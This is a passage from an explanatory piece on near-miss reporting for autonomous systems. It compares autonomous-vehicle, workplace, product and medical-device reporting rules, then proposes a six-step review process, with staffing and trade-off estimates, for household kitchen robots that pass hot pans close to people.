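In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with more specific data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Hard braking is a better basis for comparison because a sensor can measure it the same way in every car, though the type of road still affects the comparison. A federal order issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes, but not near-misses.

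### What robot makers have to report

Household robots have no equivalent of the ASRS or of California's reports. The main duties come from general rules on workplaces and products:

| Rules | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety | Employers | A death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye |
| US consumer products | Makers, importers and sellers | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt |
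| EU consumer products | Makers | An accident that caused death or serious harm to health |
| US medical devices | Makers | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again |

Under most of these rules, the pan behind the cook's elbow would go unreported. The US consumer rule could cover it, but only if the maker decided that the close pass revealed a defect. The maker could easily decide instead that the cook had stepped in the way.

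The medical rule is the most useful model because it bases reporting on what would happen if the malfunction occurred again. It already covers surgical robots. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, found 10,624 US reports from 2000 to 2013. About three quarters of them (8,061) were of malfunctions, while 1,391 were of injuries and 144 of deaths. But the rule covers devices that malfunction, and a household robot can endanger someone while every part works as designed.

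A new EU machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires some machines with software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can ask for these records to check that a machine meets the rules, but they will not automatically receive reports of near-misses.

Makers can study their own near-misses without a legal duty to do so. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoid robots are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in saying so, but a maker that disagreed could publish its close passes and what it changed in response.

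### From a close pass to a changed constraint

A workable system for kitchen robots could borrow from all of these. After the pan passes behind the cook's elbow, it would go like this:

1. The robot saves the recording and asks the people present what happened. They can also report dangers that it did not detect, and nobody punishes them for honest mistakes that they report within ten days.
2. A reader who does not work for the robot's developers judges how bad the outcome could have been with worse luck. The reader also tells the cook, who may never have noticed the pan.
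3. A named engineer has 30 days to propose a change or explain in writing why none is needed. Whoever reported the event gets a copy, unlike the controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route.
4. The engineer tests the proposed constraint on old recordings, then on a small part of the fleet.
5. The reader publishes a short account without names, so that other makers can check their own robots. In 1974, the United crew's warning never left the company.
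6. After a few months, the reader checks whether hot pans now pass people less often per trip. If they don't, the case reopens.

The second step would take too many people unless software sorted the events first. At the kitchen robot's rate of 1.5 close passes an hour, a fleet of 10,000 robots working four hours a day would log 60,000 a day. Watching a 20-second clip of each would take 42 people working full-time. If 5% of the passes involve something hot or sharp, three people could watch all of those and a small random sample of the rest, in case the software had misjudged what was dangerous.

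The fourth step shows how much a constraint would interfere with the robot's work. Suppose the engineer proposes keeping hot and sharp loads at least half a metre from anyone who is facing away. In the recordings from the first 200 hours, this would have prevented 12 of the 15 close passes with such loads, including the one behind the cook's elbow. It would also have stopped 90 trips in which the robot never came within 30 centimetres of anyone. If the robot kept getting stuck behind people, the household might switch the filter off. The engineer could instead have the robot wait and say "behind you", as restaurant cooks do, and go past only once the person has turned around or moved.
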